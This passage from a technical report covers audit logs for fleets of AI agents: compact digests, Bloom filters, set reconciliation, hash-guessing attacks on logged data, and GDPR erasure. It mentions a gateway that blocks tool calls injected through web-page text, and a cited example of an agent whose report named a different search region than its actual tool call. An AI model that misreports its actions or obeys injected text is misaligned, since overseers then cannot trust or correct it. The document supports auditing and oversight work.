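Privacy is a better reason to erase payloads. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that erases the encrypted payloads once a retention period ends but keeps the rest of each log entry. The hash chain still verifies because it covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted payload, and the system records the erasure as a new entry in the chain. An auditor can later confirm that the system allowed a particular call but cannot read its contents. This seems like a fair compromise if both sides fix the retention period in advance. Otherwise, an operator who expects an audit could shorten it.

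An off-site backup would protect the log against accidents, but the remote site's link is too slow to send one, so somebody would have to carry disks out of the building from time to time.

The auditor can also test for missing records before it needs them. Opening 20 random records each day would transfer 56 KB, which takes under five seconds on the slow link. If the operator had lost 10% of that day's records, this check would have an 88% chance of detecting the loss.

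### Folding a filter when the signal is poor

A vehicle with a weak signal may be unable to send even a filter in the time it has. Folding lets it make a smaller filter from the finished one, without inserting the items again. The 16-bit filter from the earlier example, in which an agent had read a folder and emailed a client, folds in half like this:

```
first half     0  0  1  0  1  0  0  1
second half    0  0  0  1  0  0  1  0
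folded         0  0  1  1  1  0  1  1
```

The folded filter has a 1 wherever either half had one. To look up an item, the auditor divides each original position by 8 and uses the remainder. The email to the client had positions 4, 7 and 14, which become 4, 7 and 6, and all three bits are 1. The email to a newspaper had positions 4, 9 and 11, which become 4, 1 and 3. Bit 1 is 0, so that email is still "certainly absent".

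Folding never loses an inserted item, because every 1 in the original produces a 1 in the folded filter. But five of the eight bits are now 1, so the error rate rises from about 3% to 24%.

The sender can also choose other sizes. To fold *m* bits into *m′*, it sets bit *i* of the new filter to 1 if the original filter has a 1 at any position *j* where *j* mod *m′* = *i*.

*Channel-Aware Selection of Folded Bloom Filters for Distributed Systems* (Cartmell, Cardei and Cardei, 2026) describes a sender that chooses the size of its filter according to the signal. The sender keeps the full filter and a set of folded versions whose error rates stay below a maximum, set at 10% in the paper. Each time it can transmit, it sends the largest version that fits. The receiver replaces its old filter only when a newer one has fully arrived.

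They tested this on two datasets of web addresses. For each, they inserted 5,000 phishing addresses into a filter of about 6 KB and looked up 50,000 harmless ones. They then simulated three kinds of channel:

- In the five-state model, capacity moves up and down between 45% and 105% of what the full filter needs.
- In the Gilbert–Elliott model, the channel switches between a good state that loses 0.5% of packets and a bad one that loses 10%.
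- In the Rayleigh model, capacity varies independently from one moment to the next, as when radio signals arrive by several paths.

| Channel | Measure | Folded filters | Best compressed filter | Ordinary full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state | Deliveries per MB sent | 191.6 | 66.9 | 27.7 |
| Five-state | Average age of the receiver's filter | 1.24 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Gilbert–Elliott | Deliveries per MB sent | 140.5 | 141.8 | 119.0 |
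| Gilbert–Elliott | Average age of the receiver's filter | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rayleigh | Deliveries per MB sent | 174.9 | 89.9 | 58.2 |
| Rayleigh | Average age of the receiver's filter | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.72 |

Age is the number of 10-millisecond transmission slots since the last successful delivery. The versions the sender chose had average error rates between 3.3% and 4.4%.

The gains in the five-state model look large partly because the ordinary filter fits only in the best of the five states. Cartmell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a filter folded to one fixed size. In the five-state and Rayleigh models, always sending the smallest permitted version would have delivered updates as often as the adaptive sender did, since the adaptive sender succeeds exactly when that version fits. Adapting to the signal therefore improves accuracy when the signal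 is good more than it improves freshness.

The filter also needs spare room for folding. The fleet's 12 MB filter uses seven hash functions, and folding it in half would raise its error rate from 1% to 16%. With three hash functions, a 12 MB filter would have an error rate of about 2%, rising to about 10% when folded to 6 MB. The slow link could carry the folded filter in eight minutes. Cartmell and colleagues did not test agent logs, whose contents change all day, but the method does not depend on the items being web addresses.

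In an audit, fresher updates also leave the operator less time to alter the log. The operator should send the hash of the full filter with each folded one, so that the auditor can later request the full filter and check it against the hash.

### A route in 100 bits

Some networks have to fit the record inside the message it describes. A car that is too far from a roadside unit, a fixed radio station for passing traffic, can send its message through other cars. The record should show which cars forwarded the message and roughly where they were, so that the unit can, for example, locate a jammer, but drivers may not want to reveal their exact positions.

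In *On Spatial-Provenance Recovery in Wireless Networks with Relaxed-Privacy Constraints*, Bansal, Shrivastava and Harshan (2025) divide the road into segments. Each car that forwards a message adds its identity and segment to a small Bloom filter in the message, using a secret key it shares with the roadside unit. A second filter records the links between cars. The unit has all the keys, so it can test possible routes against the filters and discard any that the cars' radio range rules out.

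Appending encrypted GPS coordinates instead would add 16 bytes for every car on the route. In a test with ten small radio devices and routes of five hops, a 100-bit location filter compressed to 77 bits on average. That took up 3.9% of a message's data space on ZigBee, a short-range radio standard, and 4.5% on the longer-range LoRa. The filter for links takes additional space.

*Low-Latency Spatial-Provenance Recovery Methods for Privacy-Constrained Vehicular Networks* (Bansal and Harshan, 2026) reduces the number of entries by having only every second or third car write to the location filter, on behalf of itself and its neighbours. The reported error rate is below 1% over ten hops with a 100-bit filter, which takes up 5% of a typical 250-byte message. An error means that the unit finds more than one plausible answer. The drawback is that neighbouring cars learn each other's segments.

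Both designs trade privacy against size. Shorter segments give the unit a more precise location for each car, but they also create more possible answers, so either the filter grows or the error rate rises.

A similar filter could travel with a task that one AI agent hands to another, but neither paper tests this. Bansal and Harshan's design would also be hard to scale, because the unit recovers the route by testing every possible chain of three cars. A fleet of 1,000 agents has about a billion such chains, and a 100-bit filter would wrongly accept tens of thousands of them. The design also assumes that every car follows the protocol, which an auditor can't assume about an agent under investigation.

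### Comparing two logs by their differences

Suppose a mail gateway logged 10,000 emails from an agent, and the agent's own log is missing 50 of them. The auditor wants to find those 50 without using bandwidth on the 9,950 entries that match. Set reconciliation methods find the differences between two lists, and the amount of data they send depends mostly on the number of differences.

One common method, the invertible Bloom lookup table, starts by hashing each entry to a short digest, here 8 bytes. Each side then adds every digest to several cells of a table. A cell holds three numbers:

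- all of its digests combined by XOR, an operation in which adding the same value twice cancels it out;
- a second hash of each digest, combined in the same way;
- the number of digests in the cell.

When one side subtracts the other's table from its own, the entries that both logs contain cancel out. Suppose that emails X and Y are only in the gateway's log and Z is only in the agent's. A small table might then look like this:

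| Cell | What remains | Gateway's count minus agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 |
| 2 | X and Y combined | 2 |
| 3 | Y and Z combined | 0 |
| 4 | Z | −1 |

Cell 1 contains a single digest, X, which the software can confirm by hashing it and comparing the result with the second number. Removing X from cell 2 leaves Y, and removing Y from cell 3 leaves Z. The signs of the counts show that the agent's log lacks X and Y and the gateway's log lacks Z, so one exchange checks for both omitted and invented entries.

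An ordinary table has to be large enough for all the differences, but their number isn't known in advance. A rateless table instead produces an endless stream of cells, and the receiver tells the sender to stop once it has enough to recover every difference. Gomes and Baquero (2025), in *Rateless Bloom Filters*, give an average of about 1.72 cells per difference when there are few differences, falling towards 1.35 when there are many. Each of their cells takes 24 bytes.

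#### Fifty missing emails

For 50 differences, the receiver needs about 86 cells, or 2.1 KB:

| Method | Data | Time on the slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 10,000 records | 20 MB | 27 minutes |
| Send 32-byte hashes | 320 KB | 26 seconds |
| Send 8-byte hashes | 80 KB | 6 seconds |
| Send a Bloom filter with 1% errors | 12 KB | 1 second |
| Rateless Bloom filter, then a rateless table | 4.6 KB | 0.4 seconds |
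| Rateless table | 2.1 KB | 0.2 seconds |
| PinSketch | 400 bytes | 0.03 seconds |

The 1% filter would fail to detect one in a hundred missing emails, while the table recovers all of them unless two digests collide. If the 50 entries were in both logs but somebody had edited the agent's copies, each entry would count as two differences, and the table would take about 4.1 KB.

PinSketch is based on error-correcting codes and treats the differences as errors in a received message. It is the smallest of the designs, but both sides need a good estimate of the number of differences beforehand. It also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. In Gomes and Baquero's tests, it took about 100 seconds to decode some 12,500 differences.

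PinSketch leaves little room for improvement. *Linear Set Reconciliation with O(d) Additive Redundancy* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods with the theoretical minimum. To find *d* differences among *n* possible digests, a sketch needs roughly *d* log₂(*n*/*d*) bits plus a small multiple of *d*. For 50 differences among 2^64 digests, the exact minimum is about 373 bytes, only 27 fewer than PinSketch uses. The paper proves that a fast method can come within a small multiple of *d* bits of the minimum, but the saving would make little difference to an auditor with 50 missing emails.

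*Range-Based Set Reconciliation via Range-Summarizable Order-Statistics Stores* (2026) uses a range-based method, in which the two sides sort their entries, compare a fingerprint for each range, and split any range that doesn't match, rather than encoding the whole difference at once. This takes several rounds, which is awkward for a vehicle that may lose its signal between rounds.

#### After an outage

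Gomes and Baquero designed their rateless Bloom filter for logs that differ much more. One side streams small filters, each with a single hash function, and every new filter reveals about half of the remaining entries that the sender lacks. The receiver stops the stream when another filter would use more bandwidth than finding the remaining differences with a table. The two sides then repeat the process in the other direction and use a rateless table for whatever is left.

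With only 50 differences, the filters use more bandwidth than they save. But if the agent's recorder failed for several hours and its log lacked 2,000 of the gateway's 10,000 emails, a rateless table alone would need about 65 KB. Under Gomes and Baquero's stopping rule, six filters from the agent's side, one from the gateway's and a small table would take about 11 KB in total.

In simulations with 100,000 items on each side, the combined method sent less data than a rateless table alone when the two sets' similarity (the share of all distinct items that both sides hold) was below 97.5%. For identical sets, the combined method still sent about 50 KB, when a few bytes would have been enough.

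#### Making two logs comparable

These simulations used synthetic items, and real agent logs would raise problems that the simulations avoid. The gateway and the agent have to produce the same digest for the same email. In Zhao's example, the agent logged tx-19 at 10:02:14 and the gateway logged it a second later, so including the time would make every email look different. Without the time, however, two identical emails would have the same digest and cancel each other out. The safest solution is probably for the agent to pass the gateway a unique identifier with each email and for both to hash that identifier with the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

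Reconciliation methods also usually assume that both sides want to find the differences. A dishonest operator could use the gateway's table to learn which emails are missing from its log and add them, so the operator should publish its Merkle root before it receives anything. A dishonest operator could also add digests to its table for emails that are not in its log. To check for this, the auditor should pick some of the matching emails at random and ask for inclusion proofs.

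Vispute and Kadam compare agent records with independent logs by checking every entry in full. Their software records tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately from the agent. A script then compares the inputs and looks for actions that appear in only one of the two records. In their example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its tool call named Ashburn. Set reconciliation would show only two unmatched digests in such a case, and the auditor would need both original records to discover that the region was wrong. Vispute and Kadam do not report how well their design works.

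## What a digest gives away

If a digest is unsalted, an attacker can find a predictable input by guessing. Designers usually present digests as private as well as small. Sharif, for example, writes that the hash of an action's full content in his Agent Audit Trail format "cannot be reversed to recover the original data". That is true of the hash function, but it doesn't prevent guessing.

### Guessing a phone number

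If a support agent calls a tool named lookup_customer with a phone number as its only argument, the record in Sharif's format contains the tool's name and a plain SHA-256 hash of the arguments. A North American number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1, which leaves 800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion possible numbers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming graphics card computes about 22 billion SHA-256 hashes a second in the password-cracking program Hashcat, so it could try every possible number in about 0.3 seconds.

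| What the operator hashed | Candidates | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| UK mobile number | 1 billion | 0.05 seconds |
| North American phone number | 6.4 billion | 0.3 seconds |
| Email address made of one of 10,000 first names, 100,000 surnames and 100 providers | 100 billion | 5 seconds |
| Email address with ten random letters and digits, at a known provider | 3.7 million billion | 2 days |
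| Phone number with a secret 16-byte salt | At least 2^128 | Longer than the age of the universe |

The attacker can compare each guess with every hash in the log, so decoding a whole day of lookups takes little more work than decoding a single lookup.

Long arguments are much safer because nobody will guess the full text of a letter. However, someone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that the agent sent it.

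### Salts, keys and matching records

A separate secret salt for each record stops this attack, but it also stops two parties from matching their records. If the operator and a mail gateway each salt their own copy of the same email, they get two unrelated hashes. Comparing their logs would then flag all 10,000 emails as mismatches.

They could instead use a keyed hash such as HMAC, which mixes a shared secret key into every input. The same email then gives both sides the same hash, and an outsider would have to guess the key. But anyone who holds the key can still hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The hashes also repeat whenever the input repeats, so even someone without the key can see that an agent contacted one unknown person forty times in a day. Changing the key daily limits this counting to a single day.

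| Hash | Who can test guesses | Who can match records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Anyone | Anyone |
| Keyed | Holders of the key | Holders of the key, though anyone can see repeats |
| Separately salted | Nobody without the record's salt | Nobody without the salts |

The second and third columns are nearly the same because matching a record and testing a guess are the same operation.

A deliberately slow hash, of the kind websites use for passwords, slows guessing and doesn't require a shared secret. If each hash took a tenth of a second on a processor core, trying every North American phone number would take 20 years on one core or about a week on a thousand. That delay might deter a curious competitor but probably not a government. The fleet of 1,000 agents would need twelve cores running all day to hash its 10 million daily records.

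### Guessing against a Bloom filter

Snoeren and colleagues argued that an eavesdropper could not read packets out of a router's filter. Their argument is reasonable for packets with unpredictable contents, but not for phone numbers.

Suppose 1 million of the fleet's 10 million items on one day are different phone numbers. An attacker who looks up all 6.4 billion possible numbers would get these results:

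| Filter's error rate | Wrong matches | Right matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 million | 1 million | 1.5% |
| One in a million | 6,400 | 1 million | 99.4% |

Without a key, the more accurate filter reveals almost as much as a list of the numbers would, although it had looked like the better choice for the remote site's slow link.

The 1% filter hides a contacted number among false matches, but it does little to protect somebody already under suspicion. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the agents contacted a particular journalist, a match raises that to 92%. Publishing a new filter every day also weakens the protection for everyone the agents contact regularly. If the other entries mostly change from day to day, a number that the agents never contacted has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching five days in a row, so on average fewer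 than one of the 6.4 billion numbers would do so by accident. A customer whom the agents contacted daily would match every time.

If the operator and the auditor share a secret key, outsiders can't do any of this, but the auditor could use the key to search for people who have nothing to do with the audit.

### Smith, Johnson and Jones

Attackers can sometimes decode filters without the key. The best-known cases come from medical research, where hospitals and registries want to link records of the same patient without exchanging names. Ordinary hashes work badly for this because names spelled slightly differently, such as "Smith" and "Smyth", have unrelated hashes. In 2009, researchers in Germany proposed giving each name its own small Bloom filter, filled with the name's pairs of neighbouring letters. The filters of similar names then share most of their bits, and a secret key prevents outsiders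 from testing names directly.

But common names produce common filters. In the 2010 US census, 828 of every 100,000 people were called Smith, 655 Johnson and 551 Williams. In a file of 100,000 patients, the most frequent filter therefore probably belongs to the Smiths and the next to the Johnsons.

Brown and Jones are harder to tell apart because they are almost equally common, at 487 and 483, but the attacker can also use the letters in the names. If the start and end of a name count as letters, "Johnson" shares three letter pairs with "Jones" and only one with "Brown", so whichever of the two filters has more bits in common with Johnson's is probably Jones. Each name the attacker identifies shows which bits stand for which letter pairs, which makes rarer names easier to decode.

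In 2011, researchers demonstrated a systematic version of this attack on names from public voter records. In later attacks, the attacker did not even need to know how the filters had been built. These attacks worked best on frequent names, so a single success rate would be a poor measure of the risk to someone with a rare name.

One defence is to add a stable detail, such as the year of birth, to every letter pair before hashing. This splits the Smiths into dozens of groups with different filters. It also makes matching less accurate, because two records for the same patient no longer match if one has the wrong year.

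The fleet's daily filter is less exposed to this attack because it mixes 10 million items in one array, which prevents an attacker from counting how often each one occurs. An operator who published a separate keyed filter or hash for each action would have the same problem as the hospitals.

### Lookups that the operator cannot read

A blinded query can restrict an auditor's searches without telling the operator whom the auditor suspects. It uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a secret number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The protocol works like this:

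1. The operator chooses a secret number *k*. It hashes each item to a point *P* on the curve and inserts *kP* into the filter instead of the item itself.
2. To look up an address, the auditor hashes it to its point *P*, picks a random number *r* and sends the operator *rP*.
3. The operator multiplies this by *k* and returns *krP*.
4. The auditor removes *r* by multiplying by its inverse, which leaves *kP*, and looks that up in the filter.

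The operator sees only a random-looking point. The auditor never learns *k* and has to query the operator for each new address, so the operator can limit the number of lookups. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for the underlying technique in 2023.

Each lookup exchanges only about 64 bytes, so testing 200 journalists takes 13 KB, or one second on the slow link. The larger drawback is that the auditor again depends on the operator, which can refuse to answer. A dishonest operator could also multiply by a number other than *k*, which would make nearly every address come back as "certainly absent". The operator therefore has to attach a short proof that it used the same *k* each time.

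### Adding noise

Another defence is to flip some of the filter's bits at random before publishing it. The protection this gives is usually measured with differential privacy. A method is ε-differentially private if no possible output is more than e^ε times as likely with a particular item in the log as without it. At ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7.

Inserting an item affects at most *k* bits, where *k* is now the number of hash functions. If the operator flips each bit with probability *q*, the result for one bit is at most (1 − *q*)/*q* times as likely in one case as in the other. For all *k* bits together,

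ε = *k* ln((1 − *q*)/*q*).

For the fleet's 1% filter, which has seven hash functions, this gives:

| Bits flipped | ε | Inserted items that still look present | Other items that look present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 20.6 | 70% | 1% |
| 46% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Flipping 5% of the bits gives almost no formal protection, yet it makes "certainly absent" wrong for 30% of the actions that took place. Flipping 46% gives good protection but makes the filter useless for checking a single action. An operator could instead flip only 0s to 1s, which would keep every "certainly absent" correct. Flipping a fifth of the 0s would raise the rate of false matches from 1% to about 3%, making a match slightly easier to deny, but any remaining 0 would still prove that an item was missing.

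Noise works much better for totals. Chan and colleagues suggest differentially private summary statistics for auditors who do not need individual records. Suppose an operator's agents sent 10,000 external emails, with no more than 50 going to any one person, and the operator wants to publish the total. At ε = 1, it would typically have to change the total by about 70, or 0.7%. An auditor could still notice if the number of emails suddenly doubled, but could not detect one forbidden email.

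### What stays readable

Even when nobody can guess the content, the rest of a record can say a lot. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the payloads in Agent Flight Recorder and describe the log that remains as free of sensitive content. But that log shows each event's tool, time, sequence number and recorder. Sharif's format leaves even more in plain text:

| Readable field | What someone could learn from it |
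|---|---|
| Tool name and time | When the agent sent an email, made a payment or searched a database |
| Address of the tool's server | Which company the agent dealt with |
| Identifier of another agent | Who received delegated work |
| Size of a response | Which of several known files the agent probably fetched |
| Result of a sanctions check | That somebody in the transaction matched a sanctions list |
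| Error message | Whatever the software wrote there, possibly including names |

The time alone is often enough to identify a particular record. If the fleet sends 10,000 external emails a day, evenly spread, it sends one every 8.6 seconds on average. A recipient who knows to within a second when their email was sent would find a single matching record about 79% of the time. They could then use its sequence number to see which tools the same agent used just before and after.

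The public learns much less, because Agent Flight Recorder publishes only a root, a link to the previous root, an epoch number, the recorder's account and a time. But the recorder publishes after every 100 events, so the time between roots shows how busy an agent is. A competitor could notice that a law firm's agent had started working through the night. Publishing once a minute regardless of activity would hide this.

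The other leaks can also be fixed, but each fix removes something that auditors use. Rounding times to the hour would leave about 400 possible matching emails instead of one. It would also hide the order of events until the operator opened the exact times. In Zhao's example, an auditor couldn't see before then that the approval came three seconds before tx-19. Hiding tool names would stop an auditor from checking emails more often than file reads. Hiding the number of actions has less of a downside, because the operator can add dummy leaves to the Merkle tree without making the root any longer.

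### Deleting from a permanent log

A person whose data appears in a log may have a right to have it erased, but removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. Most designs therefore delete the content and keep its hash, which lets anyone who has the hash test guesses about the deleted content.

*aiAuthZ* describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and decides whether to allow an agent's tool calls. Users sign each message with a personal key, so text in a web page or document cannot pass for an instruction from the agent's owner. In tests with 15 models, the gateway blocked every dangerous call that a model attempted on behalf of someone who wasn't the owner.

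A short message can sometimes be recovered from its digest, which stays in the log after the gateway erases the payload at the end of the retention period. The paper calls erased payloads "unrecoverable", but it describes a plain SHA-256 hash for messages, so anyone who can read the log can hash likely messages and look for a match. Many messages to an agent are as short as "Yes, delete it", and a graphics card would take 0.05 seconds to test a billion short replies.

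The gateway also records a reason for each decision, such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd". If it refused to open a file named after a patient and the patient's illness, the filename would apparently remain after the erasure.

Copies of the hash can also end up outside the log. For each message it accepts, the gateway issues a receipt, a QR code containing the user's identifier, a content hash and an authentication tag. Receipts are meant to survive forwarding and screenshots, and in tests 94% still verified afterward. Anyone who receives one could test guesses at the message against the content hash, and the operator can't recall the receipt.

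A salt would solve most of this. The gateway could store it with the encrypted message and erase both together.

#### Tombstones

Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original record's identifier, time and hash. The next record in the chain still contains that hash, so a verifier can accept the gap. According to the draft, this removes all personal data from the record.

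Whether erased content can be recovered by guessing depends on two hashes. The hash of the original record is probably safe if the record contained the 128-bit random nonce that the draft recommends for more trusted deployments, because deleting the nonce, like deleting a salt, makes guesses impractical to check. The draft also recommends keeping a fingerprint of the full content, which does not include the nonce. It says the fingerprint is for proving later that the erased content existed, but anyone who guesses the content correctly can use the fingerprint to confirm the guess.

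Tombstones also weaken the seal. The next record confirms the hash of the original, but no hash covers the tombstone's text. A dishonest operator could change the time, or relabel a deleted tool call as an error, and the chain would still verify. Adding an entry to the chain that contains the tombstone's hash could fix this.

#### Erasing keys

An operator can also erase a payload by destroying its key, which works even on backups nobody can find. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting the key for one event isn't enough because the recorder can derive it again from the epoch's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the operator must destroy or replace the epoch's key material. By the same logic, deleting the epoch key doesn't help if the operator keeps the master secret from which the recorder derived it.

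Erasing one person's email could mean re-encrypting many other records. Giving every event its own random 32-byte key would avoid this but would take 320 MB of storage a day for the fleet. Either way, the payload's hash remains in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that key erasure satisfies data-protection law.

### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, published the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The guidelines state that even a salted or keyed hash of personal data is personal data, and that a hash without a salt or key is generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.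 They also say that technical impossibility does not excuse ignoring the GDPR, so an operator cannot answer a deletion request by saying that the chain is permanent.

The guidelines offer a way out. Once the operator has deleted the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the salt was long and random and never leaked. They also describe "perfectly hiding" commitments, which become useless once the operator deletes the data and the random value. The standard example is the Pedersen commitment,

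*C* = *mG* + *rH*,

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve, *m* is a number computed from the record and *r* is random. For every other possible *m*, some *r* gives the same *C*. After the operator deletes *r*, even unlimited computing power could not show which *m* was the real one.

One passage in the guidelines recommends keyed hashes and commitments over other ways of putting personal data on a blockchain, but a later one advises against recording hashed personal data there at all because it is so difficult to erase. The guidelines also apply only partly to a chain that one company runs for itself. They do not discuss a Merkle root over millions of salted records, which seems far less likely to count as information about any one person.

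#### The same hash in different hands

A hash can be personal data for the operator and anonymous for someone else. In 2017, after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments, replaced their names with random codes, and then passed comments to a consulting firm. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, only the SRB could link the codes to people.

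In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether pseudonymised data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people it relates to, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions.

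The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, work out what follows from the ruling. Applied to digests of agent logs, its rules would probably mean the following:

- **The operator** still has the records, so its hashes are personal data. It must tell people who will receive them, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone.
- **An independent researcher** who receives salted hashes without the salts, and has no realistic way to obtain them, may hold anonymous data.
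- **An auditor who works on the operator's behalf** has to treat the hashes as personal data because the operator can identify the people.
- **A regulator** that can legally demand the underlying records probably holds personal data too, because the draft counts legal access to additional information as a realistic means of identification.

A plain hash of a phone number would be personal data for all four. The draft says data is clearly not anonymous if it contains easily reversible pseudonyms. A contract in which the auditor promises not to guess would help only alongside technical protection.

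The law may still change, as the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a "relative" definition of personal data to the GDPR. MLex reports that business groups welcomed the proposal as making it easier to keep data anonymous, while the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly urged EU governments not to adopt it. An operator who deletes salts on schedule and minimizes metadata would be well placed under either definition.

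### Who gains power from the logs

Chan and colleagues argue for wider logging partly because companies that provide agents may become very powerful. If a bank or a government office relies on agents for important decisions, outsiders need a way to find out how it uses them and what goes wrong. Society already demands this of people who act for others, for example through financial audits and freedom of information requests. Without records, the company running the agents may be the only one that knows what they did.

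They also make the opposite case, that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. A government or company could use safety logs to monitor what people read, buy and write. Chan and colleagues note that a handful of firms dominate cloud computing, so watching all their customers would mean watching much of society. If banks and websites accepted only agents from approved companies, users might have to choose one of those companies even if it logged far more than necessary.

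Digests prevent an auditor or regulator from accumulating a second copy of everybody's activity, but the operator still has the first one. Requiring operators to keep full records for years could even make them store more information about their users than they otherwise would. The best protection against that is probably a short retention period for low-risk actions and a longer one for actions such as payments and hiring decisions.

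Who may open records matters just as much. Chan and colleagues suggest that a third party could approve requests for identifiable records, or that users' representatives could hold the data in a trust. They would also start with voluntary standards and focus on business and high-risk uses. These limits seem sensible, but they depend on institutions that may be weakest in the countries where surveillance is most dangerous.

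### Measuring how private a digest is

A designer could test most privacy claims directly. The EDPB's draft proposes three criteria: that no record is unique, that nobody can link records to other information about the same person, and that nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. To test the third, it suggests comparing results from two versions of the data, one with a person's records and one without.

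For a digest, this becomes a simple experiment. The designer flips a coin to decide whether to insert a particular email, publishes the digest, and asks an attacker whether the email is there. An attacker who learns nothing will be right half the time. If the attacker checks only that email, the calculations for the fleet's log give:

| Digest | Attacker | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of each email | Anyone | Practically 100% |
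| Bloom filter with 1% errors, no key | Anyone | 99.5% |
| Same filter with 5% of bits flipped | Anyone | 94% |
| Same filter with 46% of bits flipped | Anyone | 54% |
| Keyed filter with 1% errors | Someone without the key | 50% |
| Keyed filter with 1% errors | Someone with the key | 99.5% |
| Merkle root over salted records | Someone without the salts | 50% |

These figures assume that the attacker can write the email exactly as the harness did. A real test should therefore also report the share of entries an attacker recovers with a stated list of candidates and amount of computing time. It should count the records that are unique by tool, agent and time, since an attacker can single those out without guessing. The designer should then erase some records and repeat the tests on what remains.

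All of this can be done with a synthetic log and a graphics card. The evaluations of Agent Flight Recorder and aiAuthZ measured outcomes such as speed, tamper detection and blocked attacks, but neither tested what an attacker could learn from the log.

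## How many errors an audit can bear

False matches in a Bloom filter give some privacy to the people an agent contacted, but they also flag people it never contacted. How much harm this does depends on what the auditor is looking for.

### Accusing the innocent and excusing the guilty

A correctly built filter can err only by returning "possibly present" for an item that the harness never inserted. If the rules forbid agents to email newspapers and the auditor looks up a newspaper's address, this error makes an innocent operator look guilty.

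Now suppose the rules require a sanctions check before every payment, and the auditor looks up the check for one payment. The same mistake makes a skipped check look as if it happened, so it helps a guilty operator.

| What the auditor looks up | "Possibly present" | "Certainly absent" |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden email | Grounds for suspicion, sometimes wrongly | Clears the operator, if the log is complete |
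| A required check | Clears the operator, sometimes wrongly | Shows that the log lacks the check |

A 1% error rate does less damage in the second row. If the agents skipped 100 of 10,000 checks, the filter would expose about 99 of them. False alarms, where an audit flags someone who did nothing wrong, would mostly come from inconsistent spelling. If the harness inserted "Acme Ltd." and the auditor looks up "ACME Ltd", the filter returns "certainly absent" for a check the agent did run.

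### A million lookups

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any of the fleet's 1,000 agents opened any of 1,000 restricted files. That takes a million lookups. If a share *b* of the queried actions really occurred and the filter has an error rate of ε, the share of matches that are true is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)ε).

With one real action in every 10,000 lookups, there are 100 to find:

| Filter's error rate | Filter's size | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
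|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 MB | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| One in 10,000 | 24 MB | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One in a million | 36 MB | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| One in a billion | 54 MB | 100 | 0.001 | 99.999% |

In this search, 99% of the matches are false even though the filter's error rate is only 1%. If a client had complained about one file and the auditor thought the complaint had an even chance of being right, a match in the same filter would raise that chance to 99%. An auditor who searches widely without a suspicion therefore needs a much more accurate filter than one who follows up a complaint. If only one in 100 million of the queried actions had occurred, 99% of the matches would be false even with the one-in-a-million filter.

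The auditor may also care about the chance of any false match, which for *Q* lookups is 1 − (1 − ε)^*Q*. At an error rate of one in a million, a million lookups produce at least one false match 63% of the time. Lowering that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100 million and a 48 MB filter, which takes 16 minutes longer to transfer over the remote site's slow link than the 36 MB filter.

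Repeating a lookup in the same filter doesn't help, because the bits haven't changed. Repeating it in a new filter every day makes a false match more likely. Suppose an auditor checks 200 journalists daily against filters with a 1% false-positive rate, and the agents never write to any of them. After a year, about 195 of the 200 will have matched at least once. With a one-in-a-million rate, there would be a 7% chance of any false match in the whole year.

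### When somebody chooses the entries

These figures assume that false matches happen by accident. Naor and Yogev (2014) point out in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* that the usual error rate holds only if whoever chooses the lookups hasn't seen earlier results. They describe a mail system that keeps a filter of approved senders and treats everyone else as spam. A spammer can open accounts and see which ones get through, and may learn enough from a few attempts to find many addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

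An attacker who can influence what goes into the filter can go further and raise its error rate. *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters*, by Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, demonstrates such attacks on a web crawler, a spam filter and a web proxy. Kumar's later talk, *Security and Privacy of Hash-Based Software Applications* (2017), gives the example of a filter with 3,200 bits, 600 items and four hash functions. Its error rate is normally 7.7%, because many insertions land on bits that are already 1. If an attacker picks items that always set four new bits, the rate rises to about 32%. The same attack on the fleet's 12 MB filter would raise the rate from 1% to 11%.

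Someone other than the operator could attack an agent log, because anyone who can get an agent to open web pages or answer emails has some influence over what the harness inserts. Filić, Kocher and colleagues note in *Deletions and Dishonesty* that malicious users can force particular items to become false positives. If the filter's hash functions were public, an outsider could therefore make it look as if an agent had contacted a certain newspaper.

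A very low error rate doesn't prevent every attack. Kumar describes a public filter of about 14 million known safe files, maintained by the US standards institute NIST, with an error rate below one in a billion. Someone could still hide a contraband file by altering it repeatedly until the filter lists it as safe.

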